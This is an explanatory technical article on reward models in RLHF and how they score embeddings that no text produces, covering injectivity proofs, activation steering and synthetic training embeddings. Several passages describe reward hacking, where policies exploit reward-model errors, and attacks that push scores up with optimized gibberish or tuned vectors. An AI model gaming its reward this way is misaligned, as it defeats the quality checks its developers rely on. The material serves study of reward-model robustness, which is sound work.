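# Reward models scored on embeddings that no text produces

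## How text becomes a score, and where points without text come in

A reward model is a neural network that learns from the preferences of people or other AI systems to give a response a numerical score. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard method for turning a language model that only continues text into an assistant whose answers people like. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Its scores then guide further training of the language model, which is called the policy in this role.

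A reward model converts text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and computes a score from them. The space of possible vectors also contains points that no text produces, and the model can score those in the same way. Some researchers create such points as easily produced training data. Others come across them while attacking a reward model or computing an explanation of a score, and a few build policies that output vectors instead of words. It is unclear how meaningful the scores at these points are, or whether a policy could exploit them.

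### From words to a number

In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) work through one comparison from PRISM, a data set of human judgements on answers from 21 language models. A user asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL replies "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises checking a recent source, and the user prefers GPT-4's answer.

To score either answer, a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its ID number. Special tokens mark the boundaries. In the layout that *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes, the order is start marker, prompt, end marker, response, end marker. The network then looks up each ID in a table that holds one row of numbers per token. This row is the token's embedding. In a model the size of LLaMA 7B, it contains 4,096 numbers.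 Some designs also add a vector that encodes the token's position.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the vector at every position, drawing on the vectors at earlier positions, and the results are called hidden states. By the last layer, the hidden state at the final end marker can carry information from the whole prompt and response. This is the response embedding, written φ(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. A small final component, the scalar head, multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the products:

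$$r(x, y) = \eta^\top \phi(x, y)$$

If embeddings had three entries instead of 4,096, a response embedding of (0.5, −1, 2) and weights η of (1, 0.5, 0.75) would give a score of 0.5 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 1.5. The head would score (50, −100, 200) the same way and return 150, because the calculation includes no check that any text produces that embedding.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) calls this design an explicit reward model. An implicit reward model has no such head. Its score depends on how much more probable the response is under the trained language model than under a reference model, usually the one training started from. Computing that score requires a probability for every token in the response. A vector that doesn't correspond to a token has no such probability, so points without text mainly concern explicit reward models.

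### What a preference pair teaches

Annotators supply choices and no scores, so training needs a rule that links the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability that people prefer response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

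The training loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of this probability. Suppose the reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The gap of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of 0.82 and a loss of 0.20. If the scores were reversed, the probability of the user's choice would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss, making larger adjustments for pairs the network gets wrong.

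Adding 100 to both scores leaves the loss as it was. As Liu and colleagues put it, preference data identify only differences in reward, so a single score has no meaning outside a comparison. Their algebra has a further consequence for points without text. If the network below the head stays fixed, the loss depends on η only through the product of η with $\phi(x, y_w) - \phi(x, y_l)$. Where no training pair differs along some direction of the embedding space, the data say nothing about the weight in that direction, and its value comes from the starting weights and the details of the training method. Ordinary answers may hardly vary along that direction, so the arbitrary weight does no harm. A vector that someone moves along it by hand gets a score that no preference ever informed. (Many developers train the whole network together with the head, which makes the picture less clean, though the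 number of comparisons remains finite.)

### How the score trains a policy

A policy generates text one token at a time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes this as a decision process. The state is the text so far, such as "The color of the sky". The action is the choice of the next token from the vocabulary, such as "is". The next state is the text with that token added. The reward model scores the response only when it is complete.

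Policy-gradient methods learn from such scores by trial and error. In one widely used version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the policy samples several responses to the same prompt and the reward model scores each. If four responses score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their mean is 3 and their standard deviation is 1.87. GRPO subtracts the mean from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which gives −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the last response and lowers the probability of those in the first two. Every token in a response gets the same number, regardless of how much it contributed.

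The update uses derivatives of the policy's probabilities but not of the reward model, which only takes in tokens and returns a number. A policy trained this way can therefore find only the reward model's weaknesses on strings of tokens.

Left to itself, the policy may drift a long way from sensible language in pursuit of a higher score. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage of training:

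$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \tau \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r/\tau}$ and rescales so the results sum to one. In the example of the two presidents, the gap of 1.5 would multiply the odds of the Ramaphosa answer over the Zuma answer by about 4.5 if τ is 1, and by more than three million if τ is 0.1. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the best policy does too, whatever the response's score.

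Best-of-N sampling uses the reward model without training the policy. The policy generates N responses, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

Both procedures can lead to reward hacking, which means raising the reward model's score without raising the quality it is meant to measure. Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to which responses the reward model misjudges. Suppose a reward model scores 999 responses correctly and overrates one poor response by 10 points. Its average error is only 0.01, but best-of-N will probably return the poor response whenever it is among the samples, and a larger N makes that more likely. Policies that exploit such errors tend to produce repetitive or overlong answers. Accuracy on held-out preference pairs is weak protection, because optimization selects for responses that were rare in the data.

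### Four kinds of input

A reward model can go wrong on inputs that are close to normal use or far from it. Ordinary text is the easy case. In one example from *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), the prompt asks for two animal species that live in the ocean, and the preferred answer is "Dolphin and shark."

Unusual but readable text has the same meaning as the original but is written differently. In the same benchmark, the answer becomes "Dolphin anw shark.", or gains ten quotation marks on each side. A person would rank the answers as before. A conventionally trained reward model in that work ranked 93.6% of the original chat pairs correctly and 78.3% after the changes.

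Gibberish is still text, even though it means nothing to a reader. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) drew 2,048 token IDs at random, decoded them into text and submitted the result to a leading reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. These strings scored −3.42 on average, against +17.48 for answers written by GPT-5. Gibberish that a policy had learned to produce by optimizing for the score reached +43.78. The danger therefore comes from searching for high-scoring inputs, since strangeness alone doesn't earn a high score.

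The remaining kind of point is a vector that no string produces. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) studied process reward models, which score each step of a solution. They appended one extra vector to flawed mathematical solutions and adjusted its entries freely to raise the score. The average score rose substantially, but nobody could enter that vector as text. The researchers note that continuous embeddings "do not appear in real-world settings", and they went on to search for real tokens.

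Token embedding space clearly contains vectors that no text produces. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens occupies at most 100,000 points in a space of thousands of dimensions, and the midpoint between the embeddings of "dolphin" and "shark" is, barring a coincidence, not the embedding of any token. The existence of such vectors is less obvious for hidden states deeper in the network, but Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove it under certain assumptions in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*.

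### Three terms that the literature blurs

An input is out-of-distribution to the degree that it differs from the training data. An input is off-manifold if it lies outside the region of the space where real data lie, which in practice has to be estimated. A vector, or a sequence of vectors, is unrealizable if no text produces it. Unrealizability is all-or-nothing, and once the network's weights are fixed, it doesn't depend on any data set.

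Whether any text produces an embedding is a separate question from whether the embedding resembles the preference data. If one entry in the response embedding of the Ramaphosa answer is changed by 0.0001, almost certainly no text produces the new vector exactly, but it is so close to a real one that a linear head will give it practically the same score. So knowing only that an embedding is unrealizable tells us little about whether its score is trustworthy. Random strings are realizable but very unlike anything in the preference data.

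| Input | Out-of-distribution | Off-manifold | Unrealizable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-written answer | no | no | no |
| The same answer with typing errors | somewhat | hardly | no |
| Random tokens decoded into a string | yes | yes | no |
| A real response embedding with one entry changed by 0.0001 | no | hardly | almost certainly |
| A free vector tuned to raise the score | usually | usually | almost certainly |

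Published papers use these terms more loosely. Zhang and colleagues accurately label their random strings "Random OOD", short for out-of-distribution. *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (2021) uses the same term for points on the line between two token embeddings, which are also unrealizable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) uses it for the embedding of the padding token, a filler that makes texts equal in length, although that embedding is an actual row of the table. Mishra and colleagues call the states reachable from prompts a "manifold", but by their own argument these states are separate points that could be listed one by one, with holes everywhere between them. A claim about one of these properties does not carry over to the others, so readers have to check which one an experiment established.

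### Where unrealizable points enter

There are four main routes, and they act at different levels of the network.

- Synthetic training data enter at the response embedding: Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, compress real response embeddings, add noise to the compressed version, expand it again and train a small reward head on the results.
- Perturbations enter at the token embeddings, either in an attack such as the appended vector above or in training, where Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, shift the embeddings a short distance in a harmful direction and teach the reward model to rank the pair correctly anyway.
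- Explanation methods also work at the token embeddings, where they measure a word's importance by moving its embedding towards a neutral baseline, often through points that belong to no token.
- Continuous policies hand the reward model vectors in place of chosen tokens, for instance soft tokens, which are weighted averages of token embeddings.

Where an embedding enters the reward model determines which parts an experiment tests. A change to a token embedding passes through every layer before it reaches the head, and the layers may damp or amplify it. A synthetic response embedding goes directly to the head, so it tests only the head.

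Some recent methods fall between ordinary text and these routes because they use the reward model's gradient, the rate at which the score changes as an embedding moves. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each token matters by estimating how the score would change if the padding token replaced it. They chose a real token to avoid "an artificial vector". To save computation, they use the gradient at the original text to extrapolate linearly to the padding embedding, instead of running the reward model on the altered sequence. They then use the resulting token scores to train a policy.

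*Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also scores only real responses and uses the gradient to decide how strongly training should adjust each token. In both cases, training uses more than a single score per response. The gradient at a token embedding describes how the score changes immediately around that embedding, where there are no other tokens. The reward model's behaviour at points that no text produces can therefore affect the policy even when it scores only real responses.

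## Proofs about which internal states text can reach

Two recent papers prove results about which hidden states text can produce in transformers, the networks behind current language models. One shows that different texts produce different hidden states, and the other that adding a vector to a hidden state almost always gives a state that no text produces. Neither paper discusses reward models, but an explicit reward model is a transformer with a scalar head on top, and the results concern the part below the head.

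### Different texts give different states

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) studies decoder-only transformers, in which each position depends only on itself and earlier positions. Let $\phi(s; \theta)$ be the last layer's hidden state at the final token of a string $s$, where $\theta$ is the network's weights. When $s$ is a prompt followed by a response, this state is the response embedding. Two different strings collide if they have the same state, and the map from strings to states is injective if no two strings collide.

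Some parts of a transformer merge inputs. Layer normalization, for example, rescales a vector to a standard length, so a vector and its double come out nearly the same. Whole texts can still produce distinct internal states, because a finite vocabulary and a maximum length allow only finitely many texts, and these states can spread out across thousands of dimensions.

The proof takes two different strings and asks for which weights the squared distance between their states is zero:

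$$h(\theta) = \lVert \phi(s; \theta) - \phi(s'; \theta) \rVert^2$$

A transformer consists of additions, multiplications, exponentials, divisions by positive numbers and smooth activation functions. This makes $h$ real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume. So if one setting of the weights separates the two strings, almost every setting does.

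If the strings end in different tokens, one can give those tokens different embeddings and set the attention and feed-forward weights to zero, so that every layer passes its input on unchanged. If the strings differ only earlier, one attention head can put almost all of the final position's attention on the first mismatch. In both cases $h$ is positive somewhere, so the two strings collide with probability zero under random starting weights. Since there are finitely many pairs of strings, the probability that any pair collides is also zero. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) had used a weaker property, which concerns the hidden states at all positions together and leaves open whether two strings share the last hidden state.

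After any finite number of gradient descent steps, different strings still have different states with probability one, or "almost surely". Each step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \alpha \nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ the step size. To create collisions with positive probability, a step would have to flatten a region that has volume onto a set that has none. That can happen only where the determinant of the step's derivative matrix is zero. The determinant is real-analytic and is positive when all weights are zero, so the weights where it is zero form a set of measure zero.

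This part of the theorem assumes plain gradient descent, step sizes between 0 and 1 and the cross-entropy loss of language modelling. Reward models finish their training on the Bradley-Terry loss. The argument extends to that loss because it is also real-analytic and, for a linear head, the determinant at all-zero weights is again positive. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to smooth optimizers such as Adam. The proof still does not cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, both common for large models.

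The proof also assumes that the network adds a learned vector for each position. Llama models instead encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention step, which allows an exception. Without a start marker, a single token and the same token repeated twice give the same final state whatever the weights, because attention averages identical vectors. The usual reward-model layout includes a start marker, which removes this exception, but a full proof for these networks would need its own construction.

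### Recovering the text, and looking for collisions

If every text has its own state, the state identifies the text. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in an algorithm called SIPIT, which reads the hidden states at all positions of one layer and recovers the tokens from left to right. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps this token and does the same for the next position. With a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, recovering a text of $T$ tokens takes at most $TV$ trials, and gradients help SIPIT try promising candidates earlier. Recovery still works if noise shifts each state by less than half the distance between the two closest candidate states.

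On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour. On two larger models with weights rounded to 4 bits, SIPIT also recovered every token, trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per position on average.

A reward model's head, however, reads only the state at the final position. In principle this vector alone determines the text, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery of the text to future work. SIPIT therefore offers no practical way to test whether any text produces a given synthetic response embedding.

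"Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible" also reports a direct search for collisions, meaning different prompts that produce the same internal state. The researchers sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and code, and compared about five billion pairs in each of six models. They counted two states as a collision if they were less than 0.000001 apart, and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two states were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. The closest pairs they inspected were nearly identical pieces of Python code that differed in line breaks at the end. In a harder test, they took the ten prompts with the closest states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions.

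These searches cover a tiny part of what the theorem claims. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows 16 billion strings of just two tokens. The searches are more useful for measuring typical distances, which the theorem doesn't provide.

### Adding a vector almost always leaves the set

Mishra and colleagues build on the proof by Nikolaou and colleagues to study activation steering, a technique that adds a fixed vector to a model's hidden states to change its behaviour. If $F$ computes the state at position $i$ from the earlier states and the current token, the steered state is

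$$\tilde h_i = F(\tilde h_{<i}, s_i; \theta) + \lambda v$$

where $v$ is the steering vector and $\lambda$ its strength. The authors ask whether any text, run through the unsteered model, gives the same state. They prove three results:

- **Theorem 4.2:** If the weights and the steering vector are both random draws from distributions with a density, the steered state almost surely matches no text's state.
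- **Theorem 4.4:** The same holds for the usual way of making steering vectors, which subtracts the average state on one set of prompts from the average on another.
- **Theorem 4.5:** Even if someone chooses the vector so that the steered state matches another text's state at one position, the states almost surely differ at the next.

The idea behind Theorem 4.2 is easiest to see with a single hidden state in a fixed network. Only finitely many vectors, when added to that state, give another state that text can produce, and a random draw from a continuous distribution almost surely misses them all. For the same reason, adding continuous random noise to a real response embedding almost surely gives an embedding that no text produces. This simple version of the argument holds even if different texts produce the same state.

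Practical steering vectors come from the model itself, so a random-draw argument doesn't cover them. The proof of Theorem 4.4 again treats the distance between the two states as a real-analytic function of the weights and constructs a setting of the weights where it is positive. The theorem assumes that the prompts in the two sets vary in length, and that within each set no position always holds the same token. Prompts in a chat format break the second assumption as written, since they all open with the same marker. The theorem probably still holds for them, because subtracting one set's average from the other's cancels much of what all the prompts share.

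Theorem 4.5 gives less protection for a reward model than for a language model. A language model produces text over many positions, so matching the internal state at one position doesn't reproduce the steered behaviour. A reward model's scalar head reads only one position, so a vector chosen to match a real response's embedding there gets exactly that response's score.

Experiments tested the theory on three small chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the largest with about one billion parameters. They used two kinds of steering vector, one that affects refusals and one that affects the model's persona, with ten prompts for each. SIPIT recovered the original prompts from unsteered states, but with steered states it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. Taking the nearest token at each position instead usually recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering.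 Running that prompt through the model produced ordinary, unsteered behaviour.

SIPIT searches only texts of the same length as the original, so its failure leaves longer texts untested. Another experiment therefore placed up to 64 worked examples in front of the prompt. In the Llama model, more examples moved the hidden states further from the steered ones. When this model copied out a steered response word for word, its hidden states still differed from the steered ones. A reward model that takes only the text as input would give the steered response and its copy the same score.

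### What "almost surely unreachable" is worth

The theorems rule out exact matches and say nothing about near ones. Mishra and colleagues leave open how close steered states come to those of real prompts. As noted earlier, a linear head scores nearby vectors almost alike. For weights $\eta$ and response embeddings $z$ and $z'$, the difference has an exact limit:

$$|\eta^\top z - \eta^\top z'| \le \lVert \eta \rVert \, \lVert z - z' \rVert$$

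With the weights (1, 0.5, 0.75) from the earlier example, $\lVert \eta \rVert$ is 1.35. A vector 0.01 away from a real response embedding therefore gets a score within 0.0135 of that embedding's score.

An input vector that matches no token can also produce a hidden state at the head very close to one from real text. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) try to recover GPT-2 prompts by adjusting a free input vector until the last layer's state matches a target, then looking for a token near the vector. At some positions the states matched well, but the vector was closer to a wrong token than to the right one. The right token was usually still nearby, since running more optimization steps and checking the 10,000 nearest tokens instead of 2,000 raised exact recovery of ten-token prompts from 66.9% to 97.5%.

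Other vectors are far from anything text can produce. Many networks apply layer normalization just before the head. This step normalizes the vector to a length of at most $\sqrt{d}$, which is 64 for 4,096 dimensions, and then applies a learned scaling and offset. If undoing the scaling and offset of a proposed response embedding gives a vector of length 640, that vector is at least 576 away from any normalized vector text can produce. This result doesn't assume random weights, and it is more informative than the theorems about whether a score is an extrapolation.

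### Counting in 16 bits

The proofs treat weights and states as real numbers with unlimited precision, while computers store them with a fixed number of bits. A response embedding with 4,096 entries of 16 bits each can take at most

$$2^{4096 \times 16} = 2^{65{,}536}$$

different values. A vocabulary of 128,256 tokens allows $128{,}256^n$ strings of length $n$, or about $2^{16.97n}$. Strings of 3,863 tokens therefore outnumber the available vectors, and at least two of them must share one. Llama 3.1 models accept inputs of about 128,000 tokens, so collisions certainly exist for a 16-bit model of this size. Most of the strings in this count are gibberish, however, and it doesn't show that any two sensible texts collide.

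The claim that most vectors are unreachable also needs restating, because it is much better supported with a limit on string length. There are about $2^{8{,}484}$ strings of up to 500 tokens, so they reach at most one vector in $2^{57{,}052}$. Beyond 3,863 tokens there are enough strings to cover every vector, though nothing guarantees that they do, and normalization rules out many vectors at any length.

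But rounding can undo a small change. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are 0.0078 apart. If the entry that changes by 0.0001 in the earlier example is exactly 1, the changed value rounds back to 1 and the vector is the real response embedding again.

Von Strauss rounded the hidden states of Llama and Qwen models and found no collisions at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none even at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights and left the states at higher precision. The theory of Mishra and colleagues doesn't cover rounding, although they got similar results with a 4-bit version of their Llama model.

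### Why a text policy cannot use these scores

How a reward model scores unrealizable points makes no difference to a policy that only produces text and learns only from scores. Let $p(x)$ be the probability of a prompt and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy answers it with $y$. The policy's expected reward is a sum over texts:

$$J_r(\pi) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

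Suppose two reward models give every text the same score but disagree as much as one likes about vectors that no text produces. Every term in the sum is then the same for both, so they assign every text policy the same value. The policy gradient, which tells training how to change the policy's weights $\theta$, is also a sum over texts:

$$\nabla_\theta J_r(\pi_\theta) = \sum_x p(x) \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

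Replacing one reward model with the other leaves it unchanged.

The same is true of an actual training run. GRPO runs that start from the same weights and make the same random draws sample the same responses, receive the same scores and take the same first step. Their policies are then still identical, so every later step is the same too. The KL penalty doesn't involve the reward model, so it doesn't change this result. Best-of-N also returns the same response from the same samples.

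One could therefore build a reward model that adds 1,000 points inside a tiny ball around some unreachable vector. Testing it on text would not reveal the bonus, and no text policy could collect it. Steering the policy's hidden states wouldn't change this, since the reward model still receives ordinary text. Unlike the theorems above, this argument works at any numerical precision and doesn't require knowing which vectors are unreachable.

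This argument has two gaps. The first is that some optimizers use the reward model's own gradient, which can differ between reward functions that agree on every text. Suppose a vocabulary has two tokens, whose embeddings are the numbers 0 and 1. The reward functions $r_1(e) = e$ and $r_2(e) = e - \sin(2\pi e)$ both give the first token a score of 0 and the second a score of 1. But at the first token, the slope of $r_1$ is 1 and the slope of $r_2$ is about −5.3, so an optimizer that follows the slope would increase $e$ under $r_1$ and decrease it under $r_2$.

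The other gap concerns the training of the reward model. The argument compares reward models that already agree on all texts, but training on embeddings that no text produces can change the scores of real texts. Suppose response A has the embedding (1, 1), response B has (2, 0) and the head's weights are (1, 0), so A scores 1 and B scores 2. Training on a synthetic pair in which (0, 1) should beat (0, 0) raises the second weight. Once that weight reaches 2, A scores 3 and B scores 2. A policy trained on the new scores will prefer A, even though it never encounters the synthetic points.

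If the rest of the network is fixed, any change that training on synthetic embeddings makes to a linear reward head will almost certainly alter the score of some text. The response embeddings of a few thousand varied texts normally span the whole embedding space, so two linear heads that agree on all those texts must have the same weights and agree on every other vector too. Reward models can agree on all text and differ on other embeddings only if the head is nonlinear or the models differ in earlier layers.

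### Which policies can exploit a disagreement

The same dependence on what a policy can reach appears in the formal theory of reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions hackable relative to a set of policies if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) > J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) < J_2(\pi')$$

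In other words, switching from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ looks like an improvement under one reward function and is a loss under the other. A single reversal is enough, however small. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition particularly strict for this reason.

Two reward models that agree on all texts are not hackable relative to any set of text policies, because $J_1$ and $J_2$ are then equal. Suppose we add a policy that can submit an unrealizable vector, which the first reward model scores at 1,000 and the second at −1,000. Compared with a text policy that earns 2 under both, the new policy is far better under the first and far worse under the second, so the pair is now hackable even though neither reward model has changed.

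This doesn't make a reward model safe to optimize with text. Its scores can still differ from true quality on text itself, and that difference is what matters in practice. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates two relevant theorems by Skalse and colleagues. Both use the fact that a policy's value is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward for each pair times how often the policy visits it. The first theorem applies to policy sets that contain an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to it. On such a set, two reward functions that each distinguish between at least some policies are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically. So on the set of all possible text policies, a reward model that ranks even one pair differently from true quality is hackable, unless one of the two measures gives every policy the same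 value.

A trained network can't realize all possible text policies, though. A fully general policy needs separate probabilities for every possible text so far, which takes far more numbers than a network has weights. The policies a network can represent therefore form a thin slice of all policies that contains no open set, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Skalse and colleagues give two examples of infinite policy sets without open sets. In one, a reward function can differ harmlessly from another by treating as equal some policies that the other distinguishes. In the second, the same simplification reverses the order of two policies.

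The second theorem covers finite policy sets, such as best-of-N sampling with N between 1 and 64. For any reward function, there is another, non-constant one that ranks the policies differently but isn't hackable together with it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition, missing from the original statement, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The theorem shows that a harmless imperfect reward function exists, but gives no reason to expect that training on preferences will find it.

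## Reward models trained on synthetic or perturbed embeddings

Some researchers train reward models on vectors that no text produces, and this training can also change how the models score real text. Tao and colleagues create synthetic response embeddings because human preference labels are expensive, and Tamber and colleagues shift token embeddings to make reward models harder to fool. Both groups tested their models on ordinary text.

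### How LENS makes preference pairs without text

The usual way to enlarge a small preference data set is to have a language model write more responses and another model rank them. Tao and colleagues skip the writing. Their method, LENS (Latent EmbeddiNg for Synthesis), works directly on response embeddings from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which have 4,096 entries:

1. Run each prompt and response through the language model and keep the response embedding $e$.
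2. Train a variational autoencoder to compress each embedding to 16 numbers and expand it again.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the 16 numbers, several times per response.
4. Keep the noisy versions that the autoencoder rates most likely.
5. Expand them to 4,096 entries.
6. Give each new vector the label of the response it came from, and train a small reward head on real and synthetic pairs together.

A variational autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns a vector into a mean and a variance for each of the 16 numbers, so every response corresponds to a small cloud in the compressed space, called the latent space. The decoder turns a point $z$ from that cloud back into a full vector $\hat e$. Training minimizes

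$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}(e, \hat e) + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z \mid e)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

where the first term measures how badly the decoder reproduces the original, and $q(z \mid e)$ is the cloud. The second term pulls all clouds towards a standard normal distribution, so that points between them also decode to plausible vectors. LENS adds a third term that pushes the clouds of the preferred and the rejected response in each pair apart.

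In the example of the two presidents, LENS would encode the Ramaphosa answer as 16 numbers, shift each by about 0.1 and decode the result into a new "preferred" vector. It would do the same with the Zuma answer to produce a new "rejected" vector. Annotators could not compare the new vectors because there is no text to read, so LENS relies on the assumption that the original judgement still applies.

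The published pairing rule also combines any preferred vector, real or synthetic, with any rejected one, even if the two come from different prompts. When the prompts differ, the pair inherits a preference label although nobody compared the original texts. That label may be wrong, because a preferred answer to a hard question can be worse than a rejected answer to an easy one.

The decoded vectors almost certainly match no text's embedding. The decoder has only 16 inputs, so its outputs form a surface of at most 16 dimensions in a space of 4,096. Texts produce only separate points in that space, as Mishra and colleagues note, and most of those points probably lie off the surface. If one does lie on it, a latent point with random noise added will almost surely not decode to it, unless the decoder maps a whole region of latent space to that one point. Even without noise, the decoder does not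 return the original embedding, and the mean squared distance between the two is about 0.83 in the main experiments.

### What the synthetic pairs did for the reward model

Tao and colleagues drew 1,000 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, which has human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and 1,000 from TL;DR, which has judgements of summaries of Reddit posts. To test a reward model, they generated 16 responses to each test prompt with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and selected the one the reward model scored highest. They used a reward model from the developer Skywork as the gold reward model to score the selected responses. The table gives the average gold score before and after they enlarged the training set to eight times its size.

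| What trains, and on what extra data | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Small head, LENS vectors | 1.43 → 2.20 | 0.78 → 1.48 |
| Small head, real embeddings plus direct noise | 1.43 → 1.46 | 0.78 → 0.79 |
| Small head, vectors from a fitted normal distribution | 1.43 → 0.94 | 0.78 → 0.43 |
| Small head, generated text | 1.43 → 1.73 | 0.78 → 1.11 |
| Whole network, generated text | 1.49 → 1.93 | 0.69 → 1.23 |

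LENS raised the gold score by 0.77 on HH-RLHF. If the gap were the same on every prompt, the Bradley-Terry formula would give a 68% chance of preferring the new pick to the old one. LENS also beat generated text, even though the text had better labels, which came from a reward model trained on more than 100,000 human comparisons, while LENS had only the original 1,000. LENS took 0.4 hours in total, compared with 5.2 for generated text.

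All the vector methods in the table produce points without text, but one helps a great deal, one has almost no effect and one does harm. Whether some text could produce a training point is therefore a poor guide to its value. The direction of the change probably matters more. Random noise in 4,096 dimensions mostly moves an embedding in directions where real responses hardly differ, while the decoder can only produce kinds of variation it learned from real responses. Vectors drawn from a fitted normal distribution aren't tied to any particular response, and adding more of them made the reward model steadily worse.

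The amount of noise also affects the gold score. With the training set at four times its original size, the score was 1.63 for a noise variance of 0.001, 1.96 for 0.01 and 1.51 for 1. The main results give 1.94 for the 0.01 setting, and one part of the appendix describes 0.01 as the standard deviation instead of the variance. Training pulls the whole latent space towards a standard normal distribution, which has a variance of 1, so noise that large should blur most of what distinguishes one response from another. The score at that setting was still higher than the 1.43 reached without synthetic data.

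One explanation is that LENS uses the label to help place a response in latent space, as well as to label the shifted vector. Its encoder has one final layer for preferred responses and another for rejected ones. When Tao and colleagues used the same final layer for both, the score dropped to 1.47, losing nearly all the benefit. Completely separate autoencoders scored even lower, at 1.35. The synthetic pairs may thus help mainly by exaggerating whatever generally distinguishes preferred from rejected responses. Some of that difference must exist in real text, or the picks would not have improved.

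The advantage held for six base models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and for seed sets from 100 to 50,000 pairs. With 100 pairs, the gold score rose from 0.68 to 0.93. For the larger seed sets, however, the baseline is the same small head on a frozen language model, and such heads improve little with more data. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) compared a head on a frozen two-billion-parameter model with a fully trained version of the same model. With 40,000 pairs, the frozen version ranked 63.9% of held-out pairs correctly and the fully trained one 68.8%. With 400,000 pairs, the frozen version stayed at 63.8% while the other reached 72.1%. So LENS may be most useful where data are scarce, and it is unclear whether it would beat full training where they are plentiful.

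### Whether the label survives the noise

Tao and colleagues support label inheritance with a theorem about $r^*$, the reward head with the lowest possible loss on real preference pairs. They assume that the weights of the head and the decoder are bounded and that three further conditions hold:

- The score changes gradually: $|r^*(a) - r^*(b)| \le L_r \lVert a - b \rVert^\alpha$ for any two vectors $a$ and $b$, with $0 < \alpha \le 1$.
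- Moving a latent point by some distance moves the decoded vector by at most $L_g$ times that distance.
- Encoding and decoding without noise never misses the original by more than $\epsilon_{\text{rec}}$.

Theorem 1 then states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, a synthetic pair made from the real pair $(e^+, e^-)$ satisfies

$$r^*(\hat e^+) - r^*(\hat e^-) \;\ge\; r^*(e^+) - r^*(e^-) - 2L_r\big(L_g t_\delta + \epsilon_{\text{rec}}\big)^\alpha$$

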